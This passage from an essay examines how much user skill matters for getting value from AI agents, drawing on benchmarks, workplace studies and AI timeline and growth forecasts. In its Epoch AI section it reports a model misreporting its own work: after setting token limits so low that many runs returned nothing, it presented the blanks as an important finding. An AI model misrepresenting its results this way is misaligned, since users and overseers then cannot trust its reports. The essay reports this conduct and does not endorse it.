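### What image generators can tell us about agents

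These image generators couldn't ask a question, open a file, remember the previous prompt or check their own work. Participants had to put everything into words, so prompting probably matters less with a current agent than these experiments suggest.

The experiments also leave out most of the other skills. Participants had nothing to set up, and the researchers chose the task for them. Checking was easy because the target and the copy were side by side on the screen, whereas a wrong total on a slide is much harder to see. The experiments therefore can't show whether user skill as a whole matters less as agents improve.

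The speed with which people adapted may carry over to agents. Without training, they worked out what DALL-E 3 could do by trial and error in under half an hour. But they saw the result of each attempt almost immediately. With an agent that works for an hour on each request, ten attempts take more than a working day, and the user may not be able to tell which attempts were good.

The replay method would also work with agents. A firm could save the briefs its staff wrote for last year's agent, run them on this year's agent, and compare the results with those of new briefs for the same jobs. If the old briefs did equally well, staff would not have needed to learn anything new for those jobs.

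### When the product makes the choice

A change to a product can immediately make a skill unnecessary. ChatGPT's users once had to choose a model from a menu, and few chose the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which made the choice automatically. Willison quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

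The subscribers are the better evidence, because they were already paying for reasoning models. Most of the additional users apparently hadn't known that the menu mattered or hadn't bothered with it, and they can't have learned much in the few days between the release and Altman's statement. Curiosity about a new model may explain some of the rise, though, and daily use doesn't show whether people got better answers. The automatic choice of model can also be wrong, so a user who knows when to ask for more reasoning may keep a small advantage.

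### Prompt techniques that models now use unasked

The best-known prompting technique is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much it still adds by comparing it with two kinds of direct answer. In one, they asked the model for only the final answer. In the other, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, so it had no room to reason.

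Their strongest model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over the forced answers but by only 2.7 over the requested ones. The second gain was smaller because Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the questions even when told to give only the final answer. Written reasoning is still valuable, but the user no longer has to ask for it. Three leading developers' flagship models now reason by default, and users can't switch this off, so asking for reasoning probably adds even less with those models.

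A user who applies a technique learned a few years ago can do worse than one who simply asks the question. Ariel and colleagues also tested five-shot prompting, in which the user first shows the model five example questions with their answers, in this case without any working. Across 29 smaller models, the examples raised accuracy on school mathematics by 2.9 points when the models had no room to reason, but lowered it by 5.7 points when the models could answer freely. The models imitated the short answers in the examples, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

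Elaborate techniques also seem to add little to simple ones. *ReasonLab* (2026) compares prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Five techniques, ranging from one extra clause to a procedure in which the model first writes three worked examples, improved accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and none was reliably better than the rest. The two that didn't ask the model to reason brought no improvement. On these questions, a user who knew only the one-clause technique would therefore have done about as well as one who knew them all. Users are also often advised to tell a model to act like an expert, but researchers who tried this with six models on graduate-level questions found no consistent benefit, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

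Tests on older models show that prompting techniques lose their value sooner for some models than for others. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had pairs of models write 218 Python functions. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 and sometimes made GPT-4o's code worse, but small Qwen models kept benefiting from worked examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting now helps much less than it once did, even in fairly small models. It attributes the remaining benefit of worked examples mainly to their relevance, not their step-by-step format.

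All these tests give the model a complete question, so they measure the effect of the user's phrasing but not of the information she provides. A mathematics problem includes everything needed to solve it, while other tasks may depend on something the user hasn't stated, such as a rule about refunds. In Li and colleagues' software projects, a model that couldn't ask questions did far better with the full requirements than with an incomplete request. Prompting tricks have lost most of their value, but it is still valuable to know what one wants and write it down clearly.

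### Whether strong models still need scaffolding

The benefit of scaffolding has changed less regularly as models have improved. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with two harnesses: a minimal one that gives the model little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product. On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On 300 tasks, that is a fall from 18 extra repairs to eight, and chance could explain part of it. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped the weakest little and the middle ones most, and its advantage with the strongest was only 0.6 points.

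The results were quite different when the agents had to write whole programs from scratch. OpenCode then raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 8.8 points and the strongest DeepSeek model's by 7.3, while weaker models gained less or nothing. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have had a lot of training on software repairs, a popular test, and so need less support with them. The researchers ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have increased the need for a good harness.

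More scaffolding isn't always better. When Hu and colleagues added components to the minimal harness one at a time, task-specific assistants raised the Qwen model's score by 5.9 points, but a component that shortened the agent's record of its work lowered it by 4.9. Choosing components well takes skill, but a user doesn't need that skill if she can install a good harness. OpenCode and Claude Code both scored slightly higher than Hu and colleagues' best combination.

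*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the part of scaffolding that users are most likely to supply, such as instruction packages. A model wrote the packages from the record of an agent's earlier attempts, and the study measured how much they helped. The table gives some of the results for software repairs and for SkillsBench, a set of harder and more varied tasks.

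| Agent's model | Software repairs: initial success | Gain | SkillsBench: initial success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points | 0% | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points | 4.7% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points | 5.8% | 15.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points | 25.6% | 5.8 points |

On software repairs, the mid-strength model gained most. The strong models already solved most of the tasks, and the weakest one couldn't make good use of the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a package in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and often ignored the instructions in those it opened. Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, gained most on the harder test. These gains are somewhat overstated because Lin and colleagues report each model's best result from three package writers. SkillsBench is also small, so a gain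 of 5.8 points there is about five tasks.

Writing the packages took little ability. Those from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, helped about as much as those from Opus 4.6, and the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any test. In one task, an agent using Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to filter out irrelevant records, and a package from either model fixed the problem. If a small model can write such a package from past attempts, a vendor could have agents write most of their own packages.

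*It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that a leading chat model did best with a light harness but a leading reasoning model did best with a strict one, so the need for scaffolding may not fall steadily as models improve. The study's 432 runs are few to divide among several models and harnesses, but the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' evidence that the types of model and task matter as well as the model's strength.

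### Harder tasks bring the gap back

A better model narrows the gap between users if their tasks stay the same. But people respond to better models by delegating harder work, as OpenAI's records of ever longer requests suggest. This could help explain why the gap between software workers and other users of Claude Code stayed the same through seven months of better models, though the arrival of new users could explain it equally well. Dividing θ by the task's difficulty, d, is one way to include harder tasks in Jahani and colleagues' formula. If the upgrade doubles θ and both users move on to tasks twice as difficult, θ/d returns to 0.5, their results to 0.75 and 0.875, and the gap to 0.125. If the harder task is also worth twice as much, both users put in more effort and reach 0.875 and 0.9375. The gap in quality is then only 0.0625, but it is worth as much as the old one because each unit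 of quality is worth twice as much.

Harder tasks may require a different skill from the one that has lost its value. To have an agent plan next year's prices, the sales manager has to decide which customers the firm can afford to lose, which assumptions she wants to approve before the agent continues, and what would make her reject the plan. A prompting course would hardly help her with these decisions, which take delegation skill and knowledge of the business. Some of them also need her director's authority.

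Economists have found similar reversals in theory. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes an earlier model in which better AI first narrows the gap between users' benefits, by making up for differences in raw skill, and then widens it, as differences in judgment matter more. The paper's own model adds unreliability. A worker with a better assistant puts in less effort, and if the assistant fails as often as before, she has less to fall back on when it does. Under some conditions, average output falls even though the assistant's successful work has improved. For example, a manager who receives an excellent draft nine months out of ten may stop keeping her own notes, and then have nothing to work from in the tenth. Her output then depends on whether she can tell when the draft is bad.

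Better models might also weaken the expertise behind that judgment. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people's ability to work alone improves with practice and declines when they delegate, and they delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. They end up either highly skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. The more capable the AI is, the more of them end up unskilled. The model leaves out many reasons to keep practising, such as professional exams, and isn't fitted to data on real workers. But if people do behave this way, a firm could need less prompting skill each year while losing the people who can check the results.

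The gap between skilled and unskilled users doesn't always return. Many office jobs don't have a harder version, so skill will stop mattering for them once an agent can do them from a one-line request. Skill also doesn't help much with tasks so hard that the agent fails no matter who is asking. It matters most for work that the agent can do for some users but not others, and each new model changes which work that is.

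The overall gap between skilled and unskilled users therefore depends on the mix of work. Suppose that 80% of the tasks people delegate are routine, and that skilled users succeed at 95% of these and unskilled users at 93%. The other 20% are new kinds of work, at which skilled users succeed 60% of the time and unskilled users 30%. The overall gap is then 7.6 percentage points, six of which come from the new work. A firm that used agents only for routine tasks would have a gap of two points and little reason to train anyone, while the users at a firm that kept giving agents new kinds of work would have to keep learning how to delegate it.

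## Whether agents can work from a plain request, and who checks the result

Freelance projects are a good test of what agents can do without a skilled user, because the jobs vary widely and each has its own written brief. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Professionals on the freelance site Upwork had already done most of them. The median job had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

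An agent received the brief and the input files and had to hand in finished work. Three people then compared the result with the professional's work. A project counted as automated if most of them thought that the agent's work was at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, met this standard in six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

Scores have risen quickly since then. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reproduces a later update in which Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

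| Agent or model | Results from | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | First results, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later update | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Later update | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Later update | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, November 2026 | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 41.3% |

No user took part, so more skilled users can't explain any of this rise. The rise is strong evidence that agents need less and less help while they are working, although they did have help before they started.

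### The help the evaluators gave

The brief helped the agents most. The freelancer who had done the job supplied it, and Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancer if anything was missing. A real client writes the brief before anybody has done the work, so she may not know what she has left out. Since complete requirements made such a difference in Li and colleagues' software projects, agents would probably score well below 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index if ordinary clients had written the briefs.

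Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involved talking to the client, such as tutoring, and projects that required teamwork. In such work, people often find out what they want by discussing it, so the user's skill probably matters more than in the projects the study included.

The evaluators provided the scaffolding too. They tuned the prompts, gave the agents tools and told them which file formats the reviewers could open. The harness made some difference, as GPT-5 completed four projects with a command-line harness and two with one that operated a computer screen. The later update paired newer models with stronger scaffolding, so the rise to 16.1% can't be attributed to the models alone. Still, one general set-up worked across hundreds of very different projects. A vendor can build that set-up into a product, so users don't have to know how it works.

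The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because nobody could send the work back. In 2025, 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted, and a user would need no skill to notice that and ask for the rest.

The index also had no comparison group of agents helped by skilled users. If such users could raise Fable 5.2's rate to 45%, skill would hardly matter for this kind of work, but if they could raise it to 80%, skill would still matter a great deal. Evaluators could measure this by having novices and experienced users direct the same agent on the same projects.

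A client also has to work out which results are good, since only about four in ten are. Suppose she tries the agent on a $200 project and hires a freelancer if it fails. She saves about $83 on average, minus the price of the agent and the cost of checking. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes per project, but they had a professional's version to compare with, which she would not have. The average saving may also be smaller if agents succeed mostly on cheap jobs. Manus's six successes were worth about $290 each, less than half the average for the index.

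### A stricter standard at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all of its requirements.

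Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still complete almost no tasks. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that work. The finding that models failed every task therefore results partly from how Epoch chose the tasks.

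A skilled user might have prevented some of the failures. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew how such experiments work would have been suspicious of so many blanks, but a course in prompting wouldn't have helped. In November, the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. A user can ask for a second attempt, but she has to understand the research to pick out the main finding.

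Good examples didn't always help either. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The sales manager's agent might likewise copy the layout of last month's report without seeing why she kept it short.

Plain requests work best when the user would be happy with many different results. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2, without further guidance, for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. It made a video that he thought was about as good as a human expert's. Almost any striking video would have met that request, whereas Epoch's chart had to make a particular point to particular readers.

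### Models that plan the work

Users of Claude Code make most of the planning decisions in their sessions, but models can now make some of these decisions as well as experts do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as training language models and choosing the data for them. A "researcher" described each experiment in words, and a coding agent ran it and reported the results. The researcher then decided what to try next.

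The researcher was either a model or one of 24 human experts, who could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Everyone used the same coding agent. The experts therefore acted as skilled users directing an agent, and the test shows whether a model can replace them in that role.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each researcher needed to reach the same score:

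compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time.

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best human attempt at each task, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

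Separating the planner from the coder made no clear difference. The older Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone, which cost about half as much in model fees. So on these tasks an agent can plan its own work without direction from another model or a person.

But the researchers always knew what counted as success, because each task had a numerical score. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule from two models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts might have done worse without the rule too. Still, most office work has no such score. A sales manager, for example, can't give her agent a formula for how useful a report will be to the board.

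The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, the test did not measure whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving.

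### Finished work that is wrong

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how delegation can produce more finished work and more errors at once. In the study, 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that a large American company had used to hire data scientists. They all used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

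The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to find a stand-in for leaving and explain what the analysis could legitimately show. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the instructions, its analysis was circular. For instance, it might label people who send few emails as leavers, then use the number of emails to predict who will leave. The resulting model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but only because the agent based the labels on the same email counts.

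Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and checked the agent's work, and they finished less. Of the 20 notebooks submitted, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had the circular mistake, so at most four people produced a working model without it.

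Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the task less demanding, but their work was no better. A company that judged its agents by staff satisfaction would have missed the problem. People's stated willingness to delegate was also a poor guide to how much they delegated.

Ma and colleagues regard these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, since 20 people are too few to separate the effect of expertise from other differences between designers and data scientists. The time limit also penalised careful people, because it was shorter than the several days given to applicants for the job. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the agent got wrong by default. A newer model may avoid this mistake, and then delegating everything would look much better.

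Other mistakes may become harder to spot, though. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones "fail more quietly", meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that a person would find only by combining several sources. Mollick likewise finds that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. If this pattern holds, a user who only glances at the result will catch a smaller share of the mistakes as models improve, even if there are fewer of them.

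### Which barriers newer products have removed

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* identified five barriers that novices faced in 2025, even on tasks the researchers had designed to be easy:

- Users had the wrong idea of what the agents could do.
- The agents worked as if users already trusted them, without giving any reason for trust.
- They didn't adapt to the different ways people like to work.
- They sent more messages than users could comfortably follow.
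- They were poor at recognising their own limits, which made it hard to work with them.

AI products have made the most progress in accommodating different ways of working. Caro-Burnett rated 35 set-ups of AI products in May 2026 and found that those offering more autonomy tended to have richer controls, such as permission settings, activity logs and approval steps. The correlation was 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products, although he chose the examples himself and rated them with ChatGPT's help. Such controls let each user choose whether to approve every change or let the agent run for hours.

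Agents may also have become better at recognising when they need the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context, asks focused questions and leaves consequential decisions to the user. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but Perplexity's agent also pauses for its user in more than a third of sessions. Each question or approval request is another message the user must deal with, so someone supervising five agents may be more overwhelmed than the novices of 2025, who each had one.

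Trust remains a problem because permission settings limit the damage an agent can do but don't ensure that its figures are right. It also isn't much easier to know what an agent can do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An upgrade like this makes some of a user's experience out of date, and the new model still fails often enough that the user needs to know where it fails. Someone would therefore have to revise any list of suitable jobs with each new model.

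### What is left for the user

Products can take over much of the scaffolding, and agents can plan the steps towards a clear goal and correct obvious faults in their own work. Being good at these things will give a user less and less of an advantage.

An agent can look up facts such as the refund rule or ask the user about them, but sometimes the user hasn't yet decided what she wants. To help with the sales manager's plan for next year's prices, the agent can work out what each option would cost, but someone with authority over prices has to choose one.

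A second agent can do some of the checking, but it is much less useful if both agents make the same mistakes. If 20 of 100 reports are wrong and a second agent catches 80% of the errors, four bad reports remain. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second agent catches only 80% of the other ten, and 12 bad reports remain. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to give them the final say on quality.

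Whoever bears the consequences also has to decide how much checking is enough. Let p be the chance that the agent's result is right, L the loss from a mistake that gets through, d the chance that a check finds the mistake, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average if

d × (1 − p) × L > k.

Suppose that a check costs $30 and finds 80% of mistakes, and that a mistake costs $500. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the check saves $160 on average, so it is well worth doing. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the check saves only $20 on average, which is less than it costs. But if a mistake would cost $50,000, the check is worth doing even when the agent is right 99.9% of the time. Better agents will remove the need to check routine work long before they remove it for contracts, medical decisions or figures that go to investors.

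In the formula, the value of a check also depends on the user's skill at checking. A user who finds only 5% of mistakes prevents $10 of losses when the agent is right 60% of the time, so the check isn't worth $30 to her. She needs to learn more about the subject, ask someone who knows it, or avoid delegating the task.

People already commission work they couldn't do or fully judge themselves. A brewery owner can pay for a logo or a tax return without being a designer or an accountant. If agents became as reliable as good freelancers, directing one might take no more skill than being a sensible client. However, clients rely on a freelancer's track record as well as their own judgment. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. A freelancer who hands in bad work also risks a poor review and the loss of future clients, and an agent faces no comparable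 risk.

A company could take on that risk by selling agents' work with a guarantee. An accounting firm might use agents to prepare tax returns, have its own accountants check the doubtful ones, and pay the penalty if a return was wrong. A few accountants could then serve thousands of customers, none of whom would need any skill with agents. This would work best for standard jobs like tax returns, where a firm can define a mistake in advance. It would work much less well for the sales manager's price plan, because a firm can't guarantee that she will like the choices in it.

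## How user skill enters AI forecasts

Whether a forecaster needs to think about people like the sales manager depends on what the forecast predicts. She has almost no influence on when an AI company will build an agent that can replace its own programmers, but she and millions of other office workers largely determine how much agents add to productivity. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that people who discuss AI timelines often mean different things, and he separates the time until an AI has some capability from the time until it has an impact in the physical world. User skill mostly affects the time until impact.

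| What the forecast predicts | Whose skill matters most |
|---|---|
| When AI will be able to do some kind of work | Staff at AI companies, if anyone's |
| AI companies' revenue | The heaviest users |
| Productivity and economic growth | Typical workers |
| Jobs | Managers who could reorganise work around agents |

The table lists revenue and productivity separately because a few heavy users generate most of the tokens. An AI company's revenue can therefore grow very fast while the typical worker hardly uses its agents. Jobs have their own row because a worker whose agent saves her five hours a week keeps her job until a manager rearranges the rest of her work.

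### Forecasts of capability

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed capability forecasts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. In August 2026 they gave the following dates, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

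| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Under this definition, only the skill of the AI company's own staff matters, not that of the average user. The staff are among the most practised users in the world. Once the company could do without its engineers, the engineers' skill would stop mattering too, but researchers and managers would still have to say what they wanted built.

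In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system could presumably write code as well, so Halstead's and Lifland's August dates for the Automated Coder are probably out of date. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

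Skill can still affect a capability forecast indirectly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lays out what would have to happen for Anthropic to be right that extremely powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. In its scenario, the speedup that AI gives the company's research engineers rises from 1.3 times in October 2025 to 1.8 times in March 2026, partly because the engineers have learned to work better with AI and the company has spread what they learned. The forecast therefore includes some learning by users, but only by a few thousand experts over five months.

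User skill also enters forecasts indirectly, through revenue. One of the AI Futures Project's three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters expect at that milestone. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the index now rises by about 15 points a year. If unskilled users cut revenue in half, this method would put the Automated Coder about three and a half months later, even though the agents would be just as good at coding. The forecasters give more weight to another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

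Slow deployment might also delay capability. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields before it can surpass experts in them. If much of that data had to come from people using agents at work, unskilled users could hold back the agents' capabilities as well as the economy. But AI companies could hire experts to produce the data, so this effect may be small.

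### Forecasts of growth and jobs

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 401 ordinary Americans and three expert groups: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with very good track records. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual American economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

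These respondents evidently expect something to limit how much AI capability raises growth. It could be unskilled users, slow firms, or work that even a very good AI can't do, and a single growth figure doesn't show how much they attribute to each. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, they expected substantial effects. That scenario partly assumes away the problem of user skill, because directing and checking other agents are cognitive tasks that such an AI might do itself.

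If AI accounts for all of the extra half point of growth, and users' lack of skill delays it by a year, the economy ends up about 0.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is less than the uncertainty in most growth forecasts. If AI added five points a year, the same delay would leave the economy about 5% smaller, so forecasters who expect the largest effects have the most reason to estimate the delay accurately.

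Several economic models also combine user skill with other factors. Directing an agent is only one possible weak link in Jones's model. The J-curve combines training with process redesign, and Caro-Burnett's "readiness" includes knowledge of the task. Amodei's estimate of how long revenue would lag behind human-level AI combines users' learning with firms' procedures, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion.

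In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, employees estimate how much faster they work with AI. Their answers include the effect of user skill, but at the level of people who build the product. Applying such a figure to the whole workforce assumes that other workers, such as accountants, use agents as well as Anthropic's engineers do.

### Turning a gap into a delay

Suppose that the amount of useful work an agent could do for a person doubles every T months, and that a typical user gets a constant share f of it. She gets as much from her agent today as a perfect user would have got when capability was f times its present level, so she lags by

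delay = T × log2(1/f).

If T is 6 months and f is a quarter, the delay is 12 months, because capability takes two doublings to quadruple. Her use still doubles every six months. A forecaster who ignored skill and predicted that agents would save office workers ten hours a week by the end of 2028 should therefore move the date to the end of 2029 and keep the same growth rate.

Growth slows only if the share falls. Suppose that it falls from a half to a quarter over 24 months. Capability doubles four times and grows 16-fold, but use grows only eightfold, which is three doublings in 24 months. Use then doubles every eight months instead of every six, and the delay grows from six months to 12. In general, if the share halves every H months, the doubling time of use is given by

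1/T_use = 1/T − 1/H.

With T = 6 and H = 24, this is 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8.

If the share rises instead, use grows faster than capability for a while. A rise from a quarter to a half over the same 24 months would make use grow 32-fold, doubling every 4.8 months. But the share can't exceed one, so a user who starts at a quarter can gain at most a factor of four from raising it. An economist who extrapolated the growth measured while the share was rising would overestimate future use.

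The share can also fall without anybody learning more slowly. Users may always trail by a fixed time, such as the six weeks or so that developers using Cursor took to start giving a better model more complex work. For a fixed lag of L months, the share is

f = 2^(−L/T).

If users lag a month and a half behind AI agents, they get 84% of what the agents can do when capability doubles every six months, and 71% when it doubles every three. Faster AI progress would therefore widen the gap between what agents can do and what people get from them, even if the lag stayed the same.

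It matters a good deal whether a user's share of what is possible or her delay stays constant. Take a user who gets a quarter of what is possible and is 12 months behind. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, a constant share would cut her delay to six months, while a constant delay would cut her share to a sixteenth. A constant delay seems more likely where people have to change their habits, because a faster model doesn't speed that up. The delay may even shrink where the product does more of the user's part with each release.

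Skill is also only one component of the share. In an invented example, access limits people to 50% of the possible value, their employers' procedures reduce this to 62.5% of what remains, and imperfect skill takes it to 80% of that. Multiplied together, these make a quarter. The delays add up:

- limited access, 6 months
- employers' procedures, 4.1 months
- imperfect skill, 1.9 months

So perfect training would remove about two of the 12 months. It would remove none in a firm where the director could still sign only five reports a week, because the shares don't simply multiply there.

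### Why nobody has measured the share

The table shows the delay that some of the figures already discussed would imply if each were the share of capability that typical users realise and capability doubled every six months.

| Figure | Implied share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All software workers' Claude Code sessions as successful as the best-rated ones | 91% | 0.8 months |
| The same for other occupations | 80% | 1.9 months |
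| Ruthenis's estimate for plain prompting | 80% | 1.9 months |
| Median ChatGPT subscriber's reasoning tokens compared with the 95th percentile | 14% | 17 months |
| Karpathy's "10X more powerful" | 10% | 20 months |

The results range from less than a month to almost two years because the figures measure different things. The first two cover only the success of tasks people already delegate, while the token figure also reflects how much they delegate and what their jobs are. Ruthenis's and Karpathy's figures are guesses.

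To measure the share properly, a researcher would need to know the value a typical user gets from an agent and the value a perfect user would get in the same job. Nobody can observe a perfect user, and the heaviest users are a poor substitute because they may waste a lot of effort and miss most of what the agent could do. The researcher would also have to count jobs the typical user never thought of and put a value on work that no firm sells separately, such as a better pricing plan.

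Dividing a measure of use by a measure of capability doesn't work either. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, doubling every 3.6 months. If both measured value, users' share would have doubled about every nine months and soon passed 100%. This suggests that an agent with twice the time horizon isn't simply worth twice as much.

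A firm could roughly estimate the share for one kind of work. It could pick a random sample of jobs from an ordinary department and have the same agent do each one twice, directed once by the usual staff and once by experienced agent users who know the subject. It could then ask customers or managers what each result was worth. The estimate would still leave out jobs nobody listed, and it would apply only until the next good model came out.

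### How skill distorts forecasters' evidence

Forecasters who ignore user skill still rely on evidence that depends on it. The AI Futures Project's favourite method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, the time until the Automated Coder arrives is

D × log2((uplift at arrival − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

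Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at arrival. From these, the formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. His estimate of 2 was a compromise between very different sources. METR's second trial suggested between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026.

| Present uplift | Source | Automated Coder arrives |
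|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range from METR's trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

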